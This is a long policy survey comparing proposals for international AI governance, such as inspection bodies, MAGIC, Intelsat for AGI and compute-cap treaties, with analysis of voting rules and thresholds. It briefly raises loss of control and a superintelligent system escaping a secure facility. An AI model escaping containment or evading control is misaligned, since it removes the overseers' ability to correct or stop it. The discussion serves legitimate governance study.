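Wasil examines how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dealt with countries that broke the rules. Both found useful evidence but depended on powerful governments to act on it.

Iran ran a secret nuclear programme until Iranian whistleblowers exposed it in the early 2000s. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Iran later negotiated a deal, in force from 2016, in which it accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The inspectors did their job, but the United States left the deal in 2018 after a change of government and restored its own sanctions, which greatly weakened the deal.

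The OPCW had less success with great powers and the countries they backed. It suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding that Syria had violated the chemical weapons ban, but opposition in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria, blocked stricter measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

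An AI verifier would probably have the same problem. MIRI's Council would have two vetoes rather than the Security Council's five, which might make it easier to act against a smaller country. But the two countries with the most chips are the most likely violators, and they would hold the vetoes.

Wasil still thinks inspection is worth having, and considers it essential for a joint laboratory too, but disagrees with MIRI about how long the delay should last. Wasil expects compliance to vary with politics, and therefore thinks an agreement should provide time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than delay advanced AI permanently. MIRI also wants time for research, but its treaty has no end date. If Wasil is right about how long such agreements last, a verifier's supporters need a plan for using that time.

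### Who asked for what in 2026

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international inspectorate, an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", in 2023, and Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper predicted that the world would end up with several overlapping institutions instead of one agency.

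By 2026 many more people were calling for international control. Some wanted licensing, which lets developers build a system if they meet certain conditions, while others wanted to prohibit building it at all. A verifier could administer either, and MIRI's draft contains both, with something like a licence for medium-sized training runs and a ban on large ones.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the nonprofit ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligent AI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, proposed that Britain first ban the development of superintelligence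 at home and then gather a coalition of states for a worldwide ban.

US senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill would direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere. A permanent ban goes further than MIRI's draft, which would let governments lift the restrictions once they judged development to be safe.

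The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, mostly wants licensing. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the institute's response to UN meetings held the same month, asked every country to require companies to show that their systems are safe and controllable, both before development and before release. Aguirre, the institute's president, also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The institute addressed these demands to national governments, so countries could meet them without creating an international body.

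Others put more weight on international institutions. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. In an earlier statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson had asked for binding rules agreed by countries globally. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, set out a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It proposed that global governance should spread the benefits of AI as well as prevent catastrophe, a wider purpose than MIRI's.

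Speakers at the UN in September asked for less than a ban. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the Security Council. Aguirre reports that they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres asked in November for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and argued that AI makers should be as accountable as those of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the starting point could be an agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

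Support for some kind of independent checking is therefore much broader than support for a treaty like MIRI's. A government that wants common safety tests has not agreed to let foreign inspectors block a training run, let alone to restrict research.

### The American objection

The United States rejects international control of AI on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a UN meeting that the government opposed efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Aguirre notes that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI a year later, in the same week as the other leaders' appeals.

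This objection applies at least as strongly to a sole developer, which would take frontier work away from American companies altogether. MIRI's draft partly answers it by giving the United States a veto, letting companies keep their chips, and having the Technical Body centralise only the tasks that its designers think must be central. But Chinese inspectors could refuse training runs on American soil. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the restrictions would hurt industry and financial markets.

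They do not expect either the United States or China to sign soon. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, replies that political will often seems to be missing until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly produces it. It suggests smaller steps in the meantime. The two countries could promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, start tracking chips at home and set up secure lines between senior officials. Later they could notify each other of large training runs and test verification methods together. None of this requires an international body, so Washington could take the early steps without dropping its objection to one.

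## The case for a body that alone may build frontier systems

Some people who want to end the race between AI companies would move frontier research into one international laboratory and make it illegal everywhere else. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the fullest version of this plan. Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, MAGIC would do the dangerous work itself and leave most other work to others.

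### Why audits come too late

Hausenloy and colleagues were answering proposals that relied on testing a system after its developer had finished it. Their argument has four steps:

- A model can become much more capable, and so dangerous, while it is still in training.
- Testing the finished model therefore comes too late.
- To stop a dangerous run in time, somebody has to watch it constantly and be able to abort it.
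- That takes a single central facility, with a moratorium on such training everywhere else.

They add that governments restrict biological weapons without waiting for someone to build them first.

The complaint about late audits is sound, because a partly trained model is already a file that somebody could steal or misuse before any auditor sees it. The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a body can monitor a training run without owning the laboratory. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, the company trains the model while the Technical Body tests intermediate versions and can order a pause.

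*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), from the same year as MAGIC, combines a similar consortium with a "kill switch" for private companies. Regulators would monitor large training runs and, in an emergency, tell the company or its cloud provider to stop the run or withdraw the model. They would hold regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. If this works, a body can intervene during training without doing the training itself. The argument for MAGIC therefore applies only to a verifier that waits until the end of a run to check it.

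A supporter of MAGIC could reply that a verifier would be slower to act than a sole developer. A company might argue about a pause, and the verifier's inspectors might see only the model versions they ask for, whereas a laboratory's own staff could see everything. The delay would matter a great deal if a model could become dangerous within hours, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't estimate how quickly this might happen.

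Some of the evidence that MAGIC's proponents cite also counts against their conclusion. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. If he is right, MAGIC's own staff could miss the same abilities during training. Miotti criticizes the companies' voluntary safety policies on the grounds that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them, but MAGIC would start with the same tests. These gaps are a reason to hold back from training more capable models, whoever does the training.

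### What MAGIC could do that nobody else could

Hausenloy and colleagues give MAGIC four features: it would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

The body would be the sole frontier developer through a ban on all other training runs above a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs, which the companies could do because they already record the size of their customers' jobs. States would also have to verify one another's enforcement. Cloud companies cannot block a developer that owns its own data centre, so in the longer run members would track advanced chips and restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the machines that make them. The paper cites an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could have assembled enough chips to train a leading model in 2023.

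The paper suggests two compute thresholds. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", a private developer would face reporting rules, closer monitoring and regular audits by its own government. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", governments would prohibit training runs by default, and only MAGIC could carry them out.

*Taking control* calls the same two lines the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, and sets stricter rules for systems between them. A company developing such a system would have to show a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to show this. Until they learn, a strict regulator might approve very little, and the monopoly would in practice begin at the lower line.

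Both papers suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone else, which Miotti describes as around the size of ChatGPT. MIRI later chose the same figure for its ban on training new models. Many existing models exceed this limit, so a government that adopted it now would give MAGIC the sole right to build a large class of fairly ordinary models as well as the most advanced ones.

Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that MAGIC would have to lower the Frontier Threshold as algorithms improve, which would keep extending the monopoly to smaller training runs. They expected the ban to leave most AI work unaffected because narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, need much less compute. They also described models below the threshold as supervised and largely controllable, a description that is harder to defend now that developers sell agents that work for hours on their own.

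### Building safely instead of quickly

MAGIC would look for safer designs. It would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and move to stronger ones only after proving the current ones safe.

One candidate is a "cognitive emulation", a system that imitates human ways of reasoning so that people can predict its limits. Another keeps an AI's knowledge of the world separate from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence such designs work, and that the designs could not compete with today's opaque models if those models had more compute.

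If safer designs are weaker or more expensive, companies that use them will lose customers to companies that do not. This gives MAGIC a reason to exclude even a company that welcomes inspectors. A verifier could solve part of the problem by holding every company to the same limit. But someone would still have to pay for years of research that might never lead to a product, and a public laboratory is an obvious candidate.

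The research could also backfire. If MAGIC learned how to get the same ability out of a much smaller opaque model and the method leaked, other developers could use it to make their largest models far more capable. The paper therefore proposes that MAGIC vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

### One secure site

MAGIC would be among the most secure places in the world. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Scientists would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and each would see only part of the work. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Singapore is one suggested location, because it has technical expertise and good relations with the United States and China.

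*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Few companies could impose MAGIC's precautions on their own staff. But governments could help several companies protect their weights, so RAND's finding is a stronger argument for state involvement than for a monopoly.

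A single site leaves fewer places to guard. It also gives spies one obvious target, and staff from many countries would make secrets harder to keep. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from 1942 to 1946. But Soviet agents inside the project passed some of its most important secrets to Moscow.

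They also concede that one secretive laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. They suggest, as an alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. MAGIC could still be the only organisation allowed to do the work, but it would lose some of the advantage of having one site to protect.

### An offer to governments

Most countries would give up little under the plan, since few could build frontier AI anyway. In return they would get some influence over the technology and a share of its benefits. MAGIC's first products would be narrow scientific tools, perhaps for finding new medicines, which it could share with every member at almost no extra cost. If it later built general-purpose systems that it judged safe, members would share the profits, though the paper does not explain how.

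This is a more attractive offer than inspections alone, though less so for the United States and China, which would give up the most and could expect a large share of the benefits without any treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues want both countries among the founders and everyone else free to join. They acknowledge that open membership conflicts with secrecy, and suggest that many countries take part in the moratorium while a smaller, selected group does the most advanced research. Most members would then have to trust a laboratory they could not inspect.

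Supporters cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Under it, governments phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer while industry moved to substitutes. This suggests that people accept a ban more easily when they have something to replace what they lose. But no international body had the sole right to make the substitutes.

The paper deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to any of this and how they would write and enforce the laws. It says only that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national moratoria. *Taking control* was more specific and described a scenario in which most of the major AI powers signed a treaty within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but none did. Miotti also cited a poll in which 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, though that sounds more like a verifier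 than a laboratory.

### Hogarth's island

The investor Ian Hogarth had described a similar arrangement, which he called the "island", a few months earlier. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), an essay for the Financial Times, used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that learns and develops by itself. Experts would try to build such systems only in a highly secure facility disconnected from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and products could leave the island only once their makers had proved them safe.

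The right to build would therefore be exclusive, but only for attempts at God-like AI, and the essay gives no compute threshold for where those begin. Hogarth also asked for a practical plan to turn the leading companies into a "Cern-like organisation" and urged them to work together more closely or even merge. Unlike the island proposal, which includes a ban, a merger would not by itself stop anyone else from building a rival system.

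### GUARD and "A Narrow Path"

In 2024 Miotti's ControlAI published a longer plan called *A Narrow Path*. It again included an international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), but countries would first adopt measures meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. According to the futurist David Wood's blog post *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (Wood, 2024), these include bans on AI that can break out of its environment and on AI that improves other AI at machine speed, as well as licences for training models and for using large amounts of compute.

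GUARD belongs to the plan's next phase, when international institutions would keep the restrictions from collapsing. It alone could lawfully do the most advanced work the treaty allowed. But the 20-year prohibition on building superintelligence is meant to bind everyone, including GUARD. MAGIC would face no such fixed period and could continue development for as long as it could prove its systems safe.

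*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from a Canadian think tank, proposes a similar division. Companies could build higher-risk systems under licence, only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk ones, and nobody could build those that pose an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safeguards. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a later proposal that builds on MAGIC, focuses more on hardware and calls for an international organisation to control computing resources.

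### Brundage's merged project

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wants many countries and companies to merge their frontier work into one civilian project. The project would include existing developers and might use several sites. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares the present situation to a world in which each building is designed and built by one person, even though a mistake could kill everyone. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher might work for different companies, and possibly neither works for the company with the most capable model.

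The order of the work matters in this plan. Members would first develop secure chips and data centres, because otherwise someone would probably steal whatever they built. Next they would do safety research together and agree on how to go beyond human-level AI. They would scale up only after that, and would distribute smaller versions of the resulting systems around the world. They might also divide the project's technical secrets among teams to make leaks less damaging, though Brundage worries that too much of this could make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

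Brundage's project would become "the leading player" over time but would not have an exclusive right to build, and Brundage expects "rogue projects" outside it. The protection would come from having far more chips and talent than anyone else. The project could then slow down for safety, and a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether. The plan leaves open how far the project would replace other developers or work alongside them, although Brundage does say that neither a company pursuing profit nor a government pursuing its own interests should develop the most dangerous AI, which sounds close to a ban.

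That makes it easier to start than MAGIC, since a few willing companies and countries could begin without a worldwide prohibition. It is also less secure, because the project would be in a race again if a large company or a major power refused to join.

### Ending the race, or getting there first

In a 2023 Time article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti argued that a laboratory without competitors could take the time it needed for safety and security. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists the same advantage over regulated private companies, but warns that centralising development could lead to abuse of power and less innovation.

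A verifier that enforced a strict limit would also end the race, but the two sides disagree about how long such a limit could last. In Wood's account of the case for a single developer, a pause may hold while only a few countries can train more powerful models, but better hardware and software will give that ability to many more people, and some rogue group will then build superintelligence. On this argument, it would be better for a carefully chosen team to build it first, with the world's leading safety researchers watching.

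Wood nevertheless prefers a pause, because even a careful team with no rivals could lose control of what it built, and a superintelligent system might escape from a secure site. Wood also thinks a pause could last longer than critics expect, because narrow AI could help detect secret projects, people would have less reason to build superintelligence once they understood the danger, and existing kinds of AI could provide many of the benefits people want. Countries could share those benefits under a pause, as they could under MAGIC. Wood would move to a single global developer later, if scientists became much better at predicting what a new system could do.

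How long a pause could last is hard to judge because it depends on future chips and algorithms. If it could last only a few years, a verifier might only make some developers wait while a less careful one catches up. But a sole developer also needs a ban on other developers to last until it has finished, and better algorithms would weaken that ban in the same way. Having a sole developer only works if safe superintelligence is possible and the developer can build it before the ban fails.

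### What Miotti asks for in 2026

Miotti shares the worry about time but now draws a different conclusion. In a June 2026 essay on a superintelligence treaty, Miotti warned that the resources needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor within a few years. Miotti asked the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban on a "trust but verify" basis. Each member country would make sure that nobody built superintelligence within its borders, and members could use export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence against outsiders who tried.

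The essay proposes no laboratory. It says no technical solution is in sight for keeping people in control of AI vastly more capable than they are. Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Miotti, also describes the goal as a ban on systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain, the two countries where Miotti once hoped MAGIC would begin.

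A ban of this kind would still allow a sole developer of less powerful systems, such as GUARD in *A Narrow Path*. The June essay neither proposes nor rules out such a developer.

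## Designs that combine monitoring with joint development

Many proposals fall between a body that only monitors and a worldwide monopoly, and they differ partly in how far any monopoly would reach. MAGIC, proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, would bar everyone else in the world from frontier development, while other proposals would bar only the countries that join, or nobody. Like Brundage's merged project, a members-only monopoly is easier to start than MAGIC but leaves outsiders free to race.

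If the inspectors and the builders work for the same organisation, it can use the same experts for both jobs, but it also ends up judging its own work.

### Intelsat for AGI

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. In January 2026 the research group Forethought proposed "Intelsat for AGI", a project modeled on Intelsat that would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

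The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. China is not a founder because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse. Taiwan and China could both buy in as ordinary members, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

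Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. This is 1,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The company in the earlier example, which wanted to run 100,000 chips for 100 days, would not need approval, because reaching the limit in that time would take about 290,000 of the same chips.

To get approval for a larger run, a developer would have to accept oversight to verify that the new model could not "meaningfully automate" AI research. Forethought's own summary of the plan is stricter, with members banning all frontier training outside the project. A companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives a reason for the narrower rule. If the project restricted only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, companies could keep working on helpful ones such as forecasting, and would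 have less reason to race or oppose the project. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible. It looks difficult, because a model that writes good software is already useful for AI research.

The treaty's legal monopoly would cover only members, so Forethought proposes rewards and penalties meant to extend it in practice to countries that stay out. A non-member would be "in good standing" if it trained nothing above the limit without permission and did not attack members. It would then receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

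### Who could outvote whom

Votes in the project follow equity, which is the share of it that each investor owns.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model or release its weights, what limits to set on the values developers train into it, and whether a country is in good standing.

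Forethought's main text says major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

If every share carries a vote, the United States would need another 14⅔ percentage points to pass a major decision. Its eight fellow founders hold 15 between them, so a decision would just pass, with 67%, if all eight agreed. But the United States could also seek support from the holders of the other 33%, so under the draft treaty it could take a major decision that every other founder opposed. Under the rule in the main text, six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need at least five of the others, and any four of them could block a decision.

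However, not every share carries a vote, because companies and individuals can buy equity but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the American share of the vote would be

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) ≈ 67.5%.

That is just over two-thirds, so under the draft treaty the United States could take even major decisions alone. It could also do so at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, and would need an ally only once other countries had bought more than 1% of the equity. Its share of the votes could be higher still, because Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and some countries in good standing would not be members. If the reserved 10% carried no votes, the United States would start with 52 votes out of 67, or nearly 78%. Forethought does not specify which shares count towards the total, so the requirement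 for the founders' agreement may be the allies' only reliable protection.

The list of major decisions does not include changing the 10²⁷ FLOP limit or approving a training run outside the project. The United States could apparently do both alone, even to benefit an American company, unless a new limit counted as an amendment to the treaty.

The allies had firmer guarantees in the original Intelsat, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions, so it had to win over at least some European members. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members did not agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members took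 most decisions unanimously. These terms were temporary, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

Intelsat for AGI would also start with temporary terms. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. With Intelsat, the United States needed other countries' consent for satellite ground stations on their territory, but a government that had controlled AGI for several years might need its allies much less.

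Forethought defends the American majority as necessary for American participation. It thinks the United States might accept some limits in return for money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Countries such as the Netherlands could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if it refused. Forethought concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's people. In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the proposal, the author reports growing doubts about whether such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might lead companies to solve the problem of controlling AI.

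### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the work among four institutions:

- National regulators would examine training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, and might eventually have to approve them in advance.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards, check whether countries followed them and help to spread the benefits of AI.
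- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.
- A partnership of allied governments and companies, led by the United States, would train frontier models.

The partnership would start with a pilot project to train one frontier model, and would build a larger cluster for each new generation if the last one had gone well. Belfield would not ban private companies from competing with the partnership, but chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first and might eventually sell them to nobody else. The partnership could pass its older chips on to licensed companies. A company could then join the partnership, adapt its models or train smaller ones. Export controls would keep China from competing at the frontier.

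The partnership could thus become the sole frontier developer among the allies without a law against competing with it. It would keep that position only as long as the allies controlled the supply of chips and frontier training still needed huge numbers of them. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or better ways to train a model across scattered sites, would weaken the case for the whole scheme.

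Belfield compares the partnership to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. The agency would monitor the partnership, the transfer of its models and the companies that receive them, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear fuel. The builder and the inspector would be separate organisations, but they would probably answer to many of the same governments, because Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. Like the IAEA, the agency would also have to both promote a technology and keep it safe.

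Allies would have less formal power than in Forethought's plan. Belfield thinks decisions by vote or consensus are unlikely, and expects the United States to decide after consulting its allies. Allies that objected strongly could withdraw their money and expertise.

Belfield also ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely American one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It is second to the American project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and Belfield notes that the field has no consensus on them.

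### A verifier that could become a developer

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), published in the same year as MAGIC, proposes a treaty that at first looks like a plan for a pure verifier. Member countries would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP, about half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-2, a 2019 model. They would also prohibit AGI and superintelligence, regardless of the computing power used to build them. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it.

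Members would also have to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. Its main job would be verification, but it would also adjust the two thresholds and study very powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. If it found "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could be lifted. The agency would thus start as a verifier, but its own research could allow it to become a developer.

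Miotti's draft does not specify whether everyone or only the agency could build once the limit ended. Until then, the agency has no clear exemption from the limit, so it might have to gather its evidence from smaller models. It is also unclear who would make the final decision on the thresholds. Governments would review them every year at a conference in Geneva, but a separate article makes the agency responsible for adjusting them.

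### A laboratory for systems too risky for companies

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes that the right to build an AI system depend on its assessed risk, with compute as only one indicator of that risk.

| Assessed risk to global safety | Who may build the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Licensed developers who meet common standards |
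| Tolerable | Only the joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safeguards exist |

"Tolerable" is a misleading label, because it covers systems too dangerous for any company to build. The laboratory may build them because, like MAGIC, it would have no competitors to rush it. Having no competitors would not help with a system that nobody knows how to control, so the ban on systems with unacceptable risk applies to the laboratory too.

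The scope of the laboratory's monopoly would change with the evidence about AI progress and safety. If AI advanced slowly and safety methods improved, the monopoly might cover few systems or none. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could reliably control it, the monopoly would cover many of the most advanced systems, and even the laboratory would not build the most powerful ones.

Scientists would estimate the risks, and governments would decide how much risk to accept. Where scientists disagreed, governments would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. Regulators already set limits of this kind in other industries. For example, nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. But the proposal's designers admit that methods for estimating the risk from an AI system are still at a very early stage, so deciding which systems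 could be licensed and which would be reserved for the monopoly would at first depend heavily on judgement.

A core group of countries could adopt the rules first, but the designers want them to apply everywhere eventually.

### A joint developer without a monopoly

Countries can also build AI together without stopping anyone else from doing so. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford research group and its partners, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity that cannot on their own keep up with the United States and China. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

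The partnership's main purpose is to make its members more independent. If a country runs its economy and public services on foreign models, another government may be able to restrict or cut off its access to them. The partnership would compete with American and Chinese developers, but Abecassis and colleagues argue that it "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful to its members. It would have no power to inspect or forbid anyone else's work.

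A joint development partnership could make the acute risk period more dangerous by adding another competitor. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would instead reduce the danger, because other developers might adopt its more responsible practices to attract scarce researchers. The partnership would also give its members more influence over international rules, which they could use to press for limits on everyone.

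These designs would have very different effects on the company that wants to train a model with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Design | Who loses the right to build | Who inspects | The company's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | The project itself | Allowed |
| Belfield's institutions | Nobody by law, but outsiders may lack new chips | A separate agency | Allowed after national checks, if the company can get the chips |
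| Compute cap treaty | All members, above 10²⁴ FLOP | An agency that also does research | Forbidden |
| Framework Convention | Everyone except the laboratory, for systems too risky to license | A separate agency under the same council | Depends on the assessed risk |
| Oxford blueprint | Nobody | Nobody | Unaffected |

### When the builder judges what is safe to build

Suppose a company in a member country wanted to train a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would need permission from the Intelsat for AGI project, which would be building rival models and whose shareholders could expect more profit if the project refused. This would give the project the same conflict of interest as a verifier with its own laboratory.

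Under Miotti's treaty, the agency would rely on its own research to show that it could build superintelligence safely. Researchers who had spent ten years on a method might sincerely overrate it, and a favourable finding would also allow them to use it.

There are two reasons to accept some conflict of interest. First, a regulator with its own researchers could largely avoid the problem feared in 1946, that inspectors would fall behind. Second, a regulator that builds nothing may be too cautious, because people will blame it for an accident but may never notice if its caution keeps a medicine from being invented.

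The Framework Convention assigns monitoring to an agency and joint development to a separate laboratory. The laboratory could train a system that was too risky for companies only if the agency recommended it and a council authorised it. A scientific commission would assess the risks, and another body would settle disputes. These checks are a stronger safeguard than anything in Miotti's draft, because an overconfident laboratory could not approve its own training run. But the council would set both the acceptable level of risk and the laboratory's priorities, so governments eager for the results could raise the risk limit. The agency and the commission would also need their own staff with full access to the models, or they would rely on the laboratory's tests.

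Inspectors from a separate organisation would be more independent, though the governments behind Belfield's agency might not welcome a report that halted their own project. Rival governments would not share that reluctance, and Belfield suggests that the partnership could be the main site for checks like those between the United States and Russia under the START treaties. The partnership would already have to tell its members when a training run would start and how much computing it would use, and it could share some of this with countries such as China, along with edited safety assessments. A rival would have good reason to look for problems, but it would probably care most about secret or military work, and might call a safe run dangerous in order to delay it. It would also see only part of the evidence, because Belfield would keep adversaries out of the project to avoid espionage.

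Miotti's treaty also provides for independent evaluators, but they would investigate what happened inside member countries. The treaty doesn't explicitly assign anyone to inspect the agency.

Governments could also keep the final decision for themselves. The yearly conference in Miotti's treaty would give them a regular chance to object, but a developer can finish a large training run in 100 days, so a run could start and end between conferences. Intelsat for AGI would give the founders more immediate protection, including model weights split among them and kill switches in the data centres. Under the voting rule in the paper's main text, any four of the eight allies could stop the project from deploying a model.

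It is less clear that the allies could stop the project from training a dangerous model, since the list of major decisions does not include starting a training run. They would have to act earlier, through the policy on how to scale up safely, which needs a two-thirds majority. If the policy named the test results that must halt training, the allies would have some control before a dangerous model was complete, but if it were vague, the United States could use its majority to decide what it meant. The allies would also profit from going ahead, because they would own shares.

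## Whether a sole developer still needs worldwide verification

A sole developer would need worldwide verification, because an exclusive right to build frontier systems is also a ban on everyone else. A government that obeys the ban will want evidence that its rivals obey it too. Supporters and critics of a sole developer agree about this. Hausenloy and colleagues make MAGIC's members responsible for "mutual verification" of the ban. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online companion to a book by two MIRI researchers, opposes a joint laboratory but argues that one would need a ban everywhere else to have time to work carefully.

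A cautious sole developer such as MAGIC would also be easy to overtake, because it would stop whenever it could not prove a system safe, and a secret project could skip the proofs.

### What a monopoly would simplify

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a monopoly to need lighter monitoring, and they are right if the alternative is licensing. A body that licenses large training runs has to decide whether each plan is safe. If every large run outside the monopoly is illegal, inspectors only have to show that a run was too large.

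But a verifier that enforces a halt like MIRI's has the same advantage, so the simplification comes from a ban without exceptions. Adding a lawful developer does not make the ban easier to check.

A monopoly that also took over most of the world's advanced chips could help in another way, because any large cluster elsewhere would be suspicious in itself, like an unauthorised uranium mine under the 1946 plan. MAGIC would not take over most chips, so inspectors would still have to watch companies' data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it.

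A lawful developer would also make evidence of banned research harder to interpret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that under a halt, inspectors should look for new training methods and unexplained improvements in models, because either would point to banned research. If a sole developer were continually making discoveries, a new method found elsewhere might have leaked from that developer, and inspectors would have to find out whether it came from a leak or from banned research.

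### How small a secret project could be

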